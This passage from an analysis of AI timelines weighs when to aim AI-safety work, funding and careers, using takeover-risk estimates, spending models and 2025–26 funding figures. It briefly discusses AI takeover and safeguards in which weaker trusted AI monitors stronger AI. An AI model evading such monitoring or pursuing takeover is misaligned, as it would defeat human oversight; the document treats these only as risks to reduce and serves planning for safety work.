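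Work to reduce takeover risk is equally valuable in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios when the risk reduction times *K* is the same in both. For work on 2027 to be more valuable, its risk reduction must therefore be larger by more than the ratio of the two *K*s. That ratio is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, for Taylor and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, for MacAskill. Without rounding the products first, the ratios are 1.31 and 1.56. A researcher who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.6 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

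The thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. If someone thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double, and work on 2027 must cut the risk 2.6 or 3.1 times as much as work on 2035. If they think 2035 is half as likely, work on 2027 is the better choice even if it cuts the risk only 0.65 or 0.78 times as much.

Taylor's figures are about four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she thinks good enough values are far more likely. The gap hardly affects the choice of date, but it greatly affects the choice between the two kinds of work. If *P* is 80% in 2027, adding 0.01 to *K* does as much good as cutting takeover risk by 3.8 percentage points on Taylor's figures, or by about 18 points on MacAskill's.

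### How firm is the lead of 2035?

Taylor and MacAskill give the risk of extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less in the 2027 scenario. In the table, though, 2035's advantage in that row is only 5% for Taylor and 8% for MacAskill, compared with 14% and 22% in the row on values and 10% and 21% in the row on reflection. This is partly because the row on values also reflects power held by perhaps a hundred people, too many to count as extreme concentration.

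Most of 2035's lead therefore comes from the two rows that are hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If 2035 had the same figures as 2027 in these rows, its lead would shrink to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill.

The Forethought note warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Its authors had expected later dates to look best, because an arrival in 2027 seemed so chaotic, and had not fully appreciated how much a Chinese lead would matter. They think the main lesson is that planners should include the value of the future in the calculation, and they put less weight on the numbers.

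### Would greater Chinese influence make the future worse?

Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If the United States dominates, she puts that risk at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. In the 2045 scenario, China accounts for about 25 percentage points of the total risk of concentration and the United States for about two.

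Giving China the same risk as the United States at each date would raise Taylor's *K* to 0.22 in 2027, 0.31 in 2035 and 0.20 in 2045. The 2045 figure would still be well below the 2035 one, because she also gives 2045 lower figures for values and reflection. Using the 2035 figures for those two as well would raise *K* for 2045 to 0.32, about the same as for 2035. So her low value for 2045 depends partly on the risk she assigns to China and partly on her separate worry that AI will have corrupted people's values by then.

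Anthropic takes a similar view of a Chinese lead in its scenarios for 2028. In one, Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum post about rule by the Chinese Communist Party, makes a more careful case for the same conclusion. It argues that ordinary people might live fairly well. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and advanced AI could help a planned economy avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But the best futures may depend on new moral ideas, and the post argues that open societies are better at producing such ideas and taking them seriously. Taiwan does better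 at this despite sharing much of China's culture, which suggests that the problem is the system of government.

Others doubt that the assumption is justified. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written from the viewpoint of someone with citizenship in neither country, asks whether anyone has properly defended it. Readers of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, point out that an American president who controlled such AI might also use it to keep power forever.

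The June post concentrates on the risk of takeover. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party, preoccupied with holding on to power, may see uncontrolled AI as a threat and restrain it sooner than Washington would. As evidence that China will slow AI for other priorities, it cites court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI and the country's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States lifted its ban. However, officials in an authoritarian state may hide problems for fear of punishment. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* also expects a Chinese lead to increase the risk of takeover, because the lead would probably be narrow and both countries would race recklessly.

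This dispute matters because Taylor and MacAskill treat Chinese influence as lowering only *K*. If a Chinese lead lowered *K* by 10% but raised *P* from 70% to 78%, the expected value of the future would stay about the same. If it lowered both, the late scenarios would look even worse than they do in the table.

Much also depends on whether a late leader would dominate at all. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual argument for an American lead assumes AI can give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper, argues that dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, so a country that reaches superintelligence a week earlier does not automatically dominate. A slow takeoff should make a decisive gap less likely. MacAskill allows for this by putting the chance that any country gains a decisive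 advantage at 90% in 2027, 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. Taylor's figures add up to 85% for both later dates, which seems high.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up with American chip production and hopes to keep its models only one or two years behind until then. This supports the expectation that China will be stronger at later dates, but catching up would not make it dominant. Some discount for one-party rule seems reasonable, since a regime that controlled the future could fix its values permanently. A large discount in 2045 is harder to justify because it requires a high chance that China will dominate everyone else.

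### More time brings more resources and more competition

Someone who accepts the thresholds still has to judge whether she can cut takeover risk more in 2027 or in 2035. Her allies would have more time to build up resources before the later date. To gauge how fast those resources might grow, Taylor and MacAskill look at the effective altruism movement, to which many people in AI safety belong, and estimate that it has grown by 10–25% a year. If the movement's resources kept growing at those rates after 2027, they would be two to six times as large by 2035 and six to 56 times as large by 2045.

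The history behind those rates also shows how quickly resources can disappear. Forethought cites an increase in committed money from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of the 2021 total came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Forethought puts growth without FTX at 24% a year, but an increase from $10 billion to $29.5 billion over six years is only 20% a year.

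Growth in one group's resources also helps less if everyone else's resources grow too. With the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, a group's influence depends on its share of the total work. If a fund provides 10% of a field's money and grows by 10% a year while the field grows by 25%, its share will fall to 3.6% after eight years and 1% after eighteen. Taylor and MacAskill expect governments and other donors to spend far more on takeover risk if they have longer to notice it. That spending would probably lower the risk, leaving less of it for anyone to remove.

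Because these considerations affect people and money differently, the Forethought note gives different advice for each.

| Goal | Who | Scenario with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI takeover | researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start now | 2027 |
| Prevent AI takeover | funders | about 2035 |
| Improve a future without takeover | anyone | 2045, tentatively |

In the 2027 scenario, skilled people are scarcer than money. New projects and researchers could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in so short a time, so people who are already experienced can achieve the most. When Taylor and MacAskill published their advice, nearly two years remained in that scenario. By late 2026 only about one remained, so anyone who must first learn the field would have little time left to contribute.

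Funders have more options if advanced AI arrives in 2035, because they can increase their spending gradually. A slow takeoff might also let them pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research as well as humans and are still under human control. Employers must find and train each person they hire, but once one AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as the budget allows.

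A later arrival favors trajectory work mainly because humanity is more likely to have avoided an AI takeover. More people will have worked on safety by then, and the most promising safeguards, which use weaker but trusted AI to watch stronger AI, work better when capabilities rise slowly. Taylor and MacAskill think the risk is probably lower at later dates, but they see one important reason for doubt. Today's models gain a deep understanding of human values by learning from human text, while a later method might train AI from scratch to win at something like a strategy game.

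This argument is stronger the more dangerous an early arrival would be. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50% if AI arrives in 2027, an arrival in 2045 can at most double it. If the chance is 90%, the later arrival can raise it by at most a ninth, and the advantage this gives trajectory work is no larger. Someone who thinks an early takeover is unlikely therefore needs another reason to prefer work aimed at 2045.

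Work aimed at a later arrival might benefit from better ideas. Researchers have analysed some threats in depth only in the last few years, including AI-enabled coups and the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, and another decade or two could reveal much better ways to prevent them. On the other hand, many safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, and they would probably have less access to a government project or a Chinese one. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell which effect is larger, so their advice to aim at 2045 is tentative.

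Delaney adds a political reason to focus on a later arrival of AI. Advocates who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them may have better prospects if the crucial decisions come after it leaves office. He also expects work on Chinese policy to matter more if AI arrives later. Taylor and MacAskill likewise see more value in building a field of AI safety in China if AI comes late, because China would be more likely to lead and the field would take years to grow. The prospect of a Chinese lead makes preventing a late takeover less valuable, but it gives people who work on Chinese AI policy more to improve.

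### Playing to your outs

Very pessimistic people may have a further reason to prepare for a late arrival. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase "playing to your outs" from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an out is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should plan for one of those draws, even an unlikely one, instead of trying to limit the damage. Delaney applies this idea to timelines. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may expect that in the cases where humanity survives, AI arrived late, so she may do more good by preparing for those cases.

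The S-shaped success curve that Delaney mentions shows when this reasoning works. Extra work achieves most at a 50% chance of success and barely helps when success is very unlikely, because too many other things would still go wrong. Each unit of effort multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, so at a success chance of *p*, the slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). People in AI safety often call this the "logistic success curve", as in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue on computer security from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

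Suppose one unit of work multiplies the odds by 1.1. The pessimist in the table gives humanity a 2% chance of success if AI arrives early and 40% if it arrives late. The optimist gives it 60% and 95%.

| | Success if early | Success if late | Gain from one unit, early | Gain from one unit, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% | 40% | 0.20 points | 2.31 points |
| Optimist | 60% | 95% | 2.26 points | 0.43 points |

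For the pessimist, a unit of work raises the chance from 2% to 2.2% if AI comes early, and from 40% to 42.3% if it comes late. The gain is almost twelve times as large in the late case, so she should prepare for a late arrival unless she thinks an early one is more than 92% likely. For the optimist, the gain is about five times as large in the early case, so he should prepare for an early arrival unless he thinks it is less than 16% likely. If both think the two cases are equally likely, she should still prepare for a late arrival and he for an early one.

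The choice between aiming early and aiming late should depend on how much extra work changes the chance of success, not on how high that chance already is. The fact that most successes happen late is therefore not enough reason to aim late. If the two dates are equally likely, 95% of the pessimist's successes come with a late arrival, but so do 61% of the optimist's, and the optimist should still aim early.

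The result also assumes that a unit of work changes the odds equally at both dates. Work on an early arrival may change them more because fewer people are doing it. For the pessimist, one early unit would have to multiply the odds by 2.2 instead of 1.1 to match the gain from a late one. The late figure of 40% may also be an average of two very different possibilities. Suppose she thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard, with a 5% chance of success, or easy, with a 75% chance. A unit of work then adds only 1.1 points, because both possibilities lie on flatter parts of the curve.

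Ladish warns against choosing a comfortable but improbable plan and acting as if it had to work. Someone with no realistic path to success should spend her time looking for one. By the same reasoning, a pessimist can put more effort into work aimed at a late arrival because she would achieve more in that case, but she should not start to believe that AI will come late.

She can also try to delay AI's arrival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who according to Bostrom think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, call for a global ban on advanced AI. Moving one percentage point of probability from an early arrival to a late one raises the overall chance of success by 0.38 percentage points on the pessimist's figures and 0.35 on the optimist's, so the two would value a delay almost equally. Both figures assume that AI delayed by a ban is as safe as AI that arrives late because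 it was hard to build.

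## How fast should funders spend?

A foundation that wants transformative AI to go well can spend its money now or invest it to spend later. Invested money grows, and the foundation will know more about the danger when it spends. But if AI transforms the world first, any unspent money may be worthless for this purpose. Every funder therefore has to choose a spending rate, the share of its capital that it gives away each year.

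Suppose money earns a return *r* over the next year, and the chance that AI arrives in that year is *h*. If a dollar does as much good next year as this year, but none once AI arrives, then saving a dollar does as much expected good as spending (1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) dollars today. Saving is better than spending only if that product is above 1. The table shows the return a funder would need under three forecasts from earlier sections, assuming the same chance of arrival each year.

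| Forecast | Chance of arrival within five years | Chance each year | Return needed for saving to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Greenblatt (full automation of AI R&D) | 50% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Invented forecast for someone persuaded by the November update | 80% | 27.5% | 38.0% |

American shares have historically returned about 8.5% a year, according to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). At that rate, a funder with Ord's forecast should save and one with Greenblatt's should spend. Modest changes in how useful each dollar is could reverse these answers. The funder with Greenblatt's forecast should save too if another year of learning made each dollar 10% more useful, and the one with Ord's should spend if competition from other donors made each dollar 10% less useful.

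### The case for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. He starts from the fact that most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, so interest is partly a reward for waiting. A philanthropist who cares equally about people in every century can collect that reward without setting back her goals. In an example from *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, $10 billion earning 7% a year grows to $8.68 trillion in a century.

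A patient funder has more reason to wait when other funders are less patient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models funders who pay for the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. If a patient funder gave early, her money would partly replace what the others would have spent, so she does better to wait until they have finished. The impatient funders benefit from spending first because they can leave the later years to her.

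80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* discusses the main risks of waiting. Humanity might destroy itself before the fund spends anything, or people might become so rich that philanthropy can do little for them. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that if poor people received the money today, they could invest it themselves. That objection matters less for AI safety, which aims to prevent a disaster rather than make particular people richer. The two risks of waiting matter much more, because transformative AI could bring either catastrophe or enormous wealth within a few decades.

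Waiting to spend also does more good only if the cost of doing good rises more slowly than the funder's investments grow. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a complicated model of how that cost changes for AI risk.

### The Cook and Corlouer model

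In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion. It spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, while influence ranges from personal contacts to legislation. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the three stocks change as follows:

- Money: d*M*/d*t* = *r*(*t*) × *M* − *x*_R − *x*_I
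- Research: d*R*/d*t* = *x*_R^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*
- Influence: d*I*/d*t* = *x*_I^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c*(*t*) − 0.25 × *I*

Here *x*_R and *x*_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The return *r*(*t*) starts at 20%, roughly the rate at which effective altruist money was growing at the time, and falls to 8.5%. Because the exponents are small, returns to spending diminish quickly. Doubling a year's research budget buys only 23% more research, so $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much as $1 billion in a single year, before accounting for research going out of date. Even a funder who expects AI soon therefore has reason not to spend everything at once.

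Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in under three years. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, which *c*(*t*) represents. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that a dollar would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success rises with preparedness along the S-shaped curve from the previous section:

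*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S*(*t*) − *S*₀)))

The constants *l* and *S*₀ set how steep the curve is and how much preparedness gives an even chance of success. The funder then chooses its spending to maximise

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the AI timeline and the integral runs over all future dates. This is the basic rule for choosing under an uncertain timeline, applied to a continuous range of dates. The last factor discounts later dates by *d* = 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might make the work useless.

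Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that finds the best path over time. It gives each stock a shadow price at every moment, which is how much one more unit would add to *U*. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research adds as much to *U* as the last dollar spent on influence, and as much as a dollar saved. If a saved dollar added more, the funder could improve the plan by spending less that year. Cook and Corlouer solve the equations numerically and acknowledge that their method does not always find the best schedule.

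### What the model recommends

The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

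These figures come from the results paragraph on how AI timelines influence spending. Nearby passages give 6% a year for the hard problem with a 2040 median, and 6.5% or 9% with a 2050 median. All of these rates exceed what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year.

The spending rate matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises *U* by 39% for a medium problem with a 2030 median, but by under 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median.

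The dates also need converting to years away, because a 2030 median was eight years away in 2022. Ord's median is now twelve years away, which falls between the table's first two columns. Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 was only about four years away, sooner than any case in the table.

### Why difficulty works in opposite directions

Funders should spend faster on a hard problem than on an easy one if AI arrives early, and more slowly if it arrives late. The S-shaped curve explains both results. Such a curve arises if, for example, every $1 billion of work multiplies the odds of success by four.

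| | Chance at the start | After $1 billion | After $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 4% | 14% | 40% |
| Easy problem | 25% | 57% | 84% |

On the hard problem, the second billion adds about 26 points, compared with 10 for the first. On the easy problem, it adds slightly less than the first. A funder who could double $1 billion by waiting would therefore gain 3.5 times as much on the hard problem as by spending now, and 1.8 times as much on the easy one. If the work never goes out of date, waiting is better on the hard problem unless AI is more than 71% likely to arrive before the money doubles. On the easy problem, that threshold is 46%.

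If AI will almost certainly arrive first, waiting is pointless whether the problem is hard or easy. A funder with a hard problem then has to keep spending until each extra dollar achieves much more, because stopping halfway achieves little. With an easy problem, the early money does most of the good, so the funder loses less by keeping some back in case AI arrives late.

In the model, a funder who expects AI soon should rarely save everything for a late arrival, as the pessimist in the previous section might. Cook and Corlouer's example of an exception has a 0.1% chance of success today, a very low discount rate, and research that can largely replace influence. Even a funder whose median forecast for AI's arrival is 2050 should spend fast if research can't replace influence and influence is fading or becoming expensive.

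### A fire alarm before arrival

The main results assume that AI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a period just before arrival when the funder knows the date and can spend part of its remaining money. *U* rises by 36% if the funder can spend 10% over six months, and by 56% if it can spend 20% over a year.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the prospect of a warning raises the spending rate before the alarm. This surprised them, as a warning might seem a good reason to save. Their inputs suggest an explanation. Last-minute spending has sharply diminishing returns, so doubling it buys only 3.5% more research and 7% more influence. But doubling the research or influence that already exists makes last-minute spending on it 23% more productive. Earlier work therefore helps more than a large reserve when the alarm comes.

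The 36% and 56% figures are unreliable, though. The model raises spending to one power before the alarm and a different power after it, so the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. Research spending of $100 million a year buys 32% as much after the alarm as before if the unit is a million dollars, but 1% as much if the unit is one dollar. The practical advice is still sensible: a funder should decide in advance what would count as an alarm and what it would then pay for.

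### How far to trust the percentages

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of starting capital is based on $32 billion, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. The model holds the returns to spending fixed, although funders can improve them by training staff and helping new organisations start. Cook and Corlouer think the model's greatest weakness is that it barely counts research that others would do anyway.

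Another problem is that real funders respond to one another. If one funder expects another to spend heavily now, it may save for later, and the other may then spend even faster. Each funder's best schedule depends on everyone else's, so this is a game rather than a problem with a single best answer. Trammell treats it as a game, which partly explains why his conclusions are so different.

In November 2022, Cook reran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan that changed the rate once was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. For someone unsure of the inputs, those figures are a better guide than 35%. But the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040 at the time, so the same exercise would probably give higher rates today. Forethought's advice that funders should look to about 2035 is a reason to hold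 back some money, but not most of it.

### What funders spent in 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from the funding platform Manifund, estimates that AI safety funding has roughly tripled in a year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
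| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $0.57 billion | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some of these funders give through others. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving's share of the total fell from 72% to 54% in a year, so a model with one funder describes the field less well than it did.

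Coefficient's main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had about $21 billion left in late 2025 and had given away over $600 million that fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That is about 3% of their money a year across all causes, although they want to give it away as quickly as they can. Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would be nearly 10% of the couple's money if all of it came from them, but about half of the $2 billion is a one-off increase for global health.

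The OpenAI Foundation is spending far more slowly. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it promised at least $1 billion in 2026 and holds a stake worth about $130 billion. The promised minimum is under 1% of that stake, and much of the money will go to health and other causes. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

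Much more money may follow. TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, which would provide $37 billion a year at a 10% spending rate. If a tenth of that annual amount went to AI safety, the field's funding would triple again. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) reports that Anthropic has separately pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion, to a public benefit fund.

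Most of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of his commenters reported that Claude estimated 10%, but would have guessed higher. At 10%, a fund that held only AI shares would have an expected loss of 8% from such a crash. It could avoid much of that loss by moving money into other assets, without giving it away any sooner. Another commenter thinks a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

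### Is money or good projects scarcer?

Many good projects were still short of money in 2025. Zvi's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* draws on his work recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he struggled in 2021 to find applications worth funding. By 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could support.

By late 2026, large funders of technical research had more trouble finding and assessing projects than paying for them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but depend on very few advisers. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient's actions support the claim. It is inviting founders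 to start new safety organisations, with potentially $200 million or more for those that can grow.

Political work has different shortages. Leicht, in *The Flood*, counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, and warns that giving large sums to so few visible groups could provoke a backlash. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money, so they still need small donors even if foundations become much richer.

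A funder that can't find enough good projects should help create them rather than wait for them to appear. Suppose it has $10 billion and wants to spend $2 billion a year, but can find good uses for only $300 million. If hiring grantmakers and backing new founders doubles that amount every year, it will pass $2 billion in the fourth year. If the funder first waits two years for a clearer view of AI timelines, it will get there in the sixth. On Ord's forecast, the chance that AI arrives is about 12% before the start of the fourth year and 20% before the start of the sixth.

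## How should timelines affect a career?

A foundation can invest this year's money and spend it in 2035. A person can't save her working hours, but she can use them to build career capital: the skills, credentials, reputation and contacts that make her more effective later. Career capital can grow much faster than a share portfolio, but she bears the consequences if her guess about AI timelines is wrong.

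### A master's degree, step by step

Multiplier, Coefficient Giving's newsletter, works through one such choice with numbers, using an example from a member of Coefficient's AI policy staff who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tlevin. In the example, someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's in public policy. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. After that it would make no difference, because the rest of her record would matter more.

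If she plans for a single date, the end of 2033, she gets seven years of work with the job and five with the degree. Those five years count 1.4 times as much, so the two options tie (5 × 1.4 = 7). When tlevin replaces the single date with a spread of arrival dates, the degree is barely better.

The next step is to ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Ryan Greenblatt told tlevin that he would put roughly 15% of this "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is noticeably later than his forecast for AI itself, which gives even odds that AI R&D will be fully automated by March 2031. Later decisions favour the degree, which now leads 63 to 60.

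Finally, tlevin weights work by its leverage. Work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in 2029–2036, because fewer people will be helping and it is clearer what needs doing. Work after 2036 counts a third as much as work in 2029–2036. With these weights, the job scores well ahead, 90 to 63.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Job | Degree | Leverage | Job, with leverage | Degree, with leverage |
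|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total to 2036 | 60% | 60 | 63 | | 90 | 63 |

The table leaves out the years after 2036 because they add the same amount to both options. The author seems to have applied the lesson to their own career, and will probably not go back to a master's after a four-year leave of absence.

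### How much depends on one multiplier

Let *m* be the weight on work before 2029. The two options tie when 1.4 × 45 = 15*m* + 45, which gives *m* = 1.2. The degree is better for someone who gives early work 10% extra weight, and the job is better for someone who gives it 30%.

The evidence for a weight of 3 is thin. The number comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient ran in 2024. But the weight would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.5 to change the conclusion, so someone who thinks 3 is roughly right has a clear case for the job if she accepts the rest of the example.

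She may not accept everything else. The next table changes the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | The degree wins if early work has a weight below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| The degree makes her twice as effective, not 1.4 times | 3.0 |
| A third of the important decisions before 2029 have already happened | 1.8 |
| While studying, she does a quarter of the useful work she would do in the job | 1.6 |
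| The 40% gain lasts beyond 2036 | 1.6 |
| The last three changes together | 3.1 |

All of these changes are plausible. Many students do internships or write a thesis on the subject they want to work on, and tlevin thinks people have probably already made some of the important decisions. With the last three changes combined, the degree comes out ahead by 89 to 88, even if early work counts three times as much.

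News about AI can push the result the other way. Suppose signs of faster progress persuade someone to assign 25% of decision importance to the years before 2029, 25% to the next four years and 15% to the four after that. The job then leads by 65 to 56, even if she gives early work no extra weight.

### How fast career capital grows

Benjamin Todd suggests that the gain could be much larger than 40%. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. In an interview recorded for its podcast in May 2026, he compared a fresh graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government, and guessed that the second person could do perhaps 10 or 100 times as much to help.

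A tenfold gain could justify a very long wait. With tlevin's weights, someone who achieved nothing until 2037 and was then ten times as effective would score 133, compared with 103 for someone who stayed at entry level throughout. But Todd is comparing people at two stages of a career, not two routes. Whoever takes the job in 2027 will also gain experience. If she is five times as effective by 2037 anyway, the job scores 157 even without counting her progress before then, and the long wait is a mistake. The relevant gain is the extra career capital she would get from the slow route compared with the fast one.

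Todd suggests that people picture two curves, a rising one for their own ability to help and a falling one for the leverage of work on AI. He puts the best year for a person's impact where the curves cross. That works as a picture, but impact depends on the product of ability and leverage, so the best year is the one in which ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage and the chance of being in time are falling.

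Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26% a year. On Greenblatt's forecast, assuming the same chance of arrival each year, a person whose influence grows that fast should aim for a later year as long as leverage falls by less than about 9% a year. On Toby Ord's forecast, the limit is 17%. An established official whose influence grows by only 5% a year gains almost nothing by waiting, even on Ord's forecast.

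Todd passed up a slow bet that might have paid off. In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Some who did are now in senior positions at non-profits, in safety research teams or in government. Todd carried on building the effective altruism movement, because it suited his skills better and its members could move to whichever problem turned out to matter most. He now almost wishes he had taken the advice. However, his examples are people who succeeded, and he doesn't say how many tried.

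### Why people with the same forecast should aim at different dates

People who agree about AI timelines can still have reason to prepare for different ones. Suppose a 50-year-old official and a 20-year-old student both think AI is equally likely to arrive before 2032 or after, and both count work for an early arrival three times as much as work for a late one. The official could do 10 units of useful work for an early arrival or 12 for a late one, while the student could do 1 or 8. After weighting, the official's totals are 30 and 12 and the student's are 3 and 8, so the official should prepare for an early arrival and the student for a late one. Their choices would differ at any probability of early arrival between 29% and 73%.

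Todd similarly thinks younger people should usually plan for AGI in the early 2030s or somewhat later, while established people can concentrate on the next few years. Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another interview with him, presents the question as when your own impact will peak rather than when AGI will arrive.

Having access now matters for the same reason as seniority. An engineer at a leading AI company or an adviser to a minister can influence a decision next month. If she leaves for a two-year degree, she gives up much more than a graduate with no contacts would. She loses that influence during the years that tlevin weights most heavily, and she may not get her position back.

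Many US government jobs are open only to citizens, and an immigrant may need many years to become one. She might have no way into those jobs by 2029 but a good chance by 2040. If she wants to help sooner, she could work for her home country's government, a company or a non-profit. Todd discusses citizenship, along with skills, contacts and savings, in Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025).

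Personal fit is harder to predict, partly because people's interests change. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and was most drawn to the philosophy of mind. She then worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her policy experience would have been useful even if AI had stalled, which made it a less risky choice than narrow training for one year's AI systems.

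Training can also lose its value before transformative AI arrives. Todd gives the example of a job in which AI can do 0.5% of the work in one year and gets eight times better every year, so it can do 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and nearly everything in the fourth. He doesn't expect every job to follow this pattern. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their employment in the United States has risen although AI can read many scans.

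Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for the podcast, lists the skills that Todd expects to gain value, including complex physical work, dealing with people, judgement in messy situations, and checking or directing what AI produces. Todd still advises a student who could become a consultant not to retrain as a plumber, because office jobs pay much more today and trades might take a long time to overtake them. He suggests that the student look for office work that relies on management or social skills. He thinks the case for learning a trade is stronger than before only for students who were already undecided about college.

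### Routes from a few months to fifteen years

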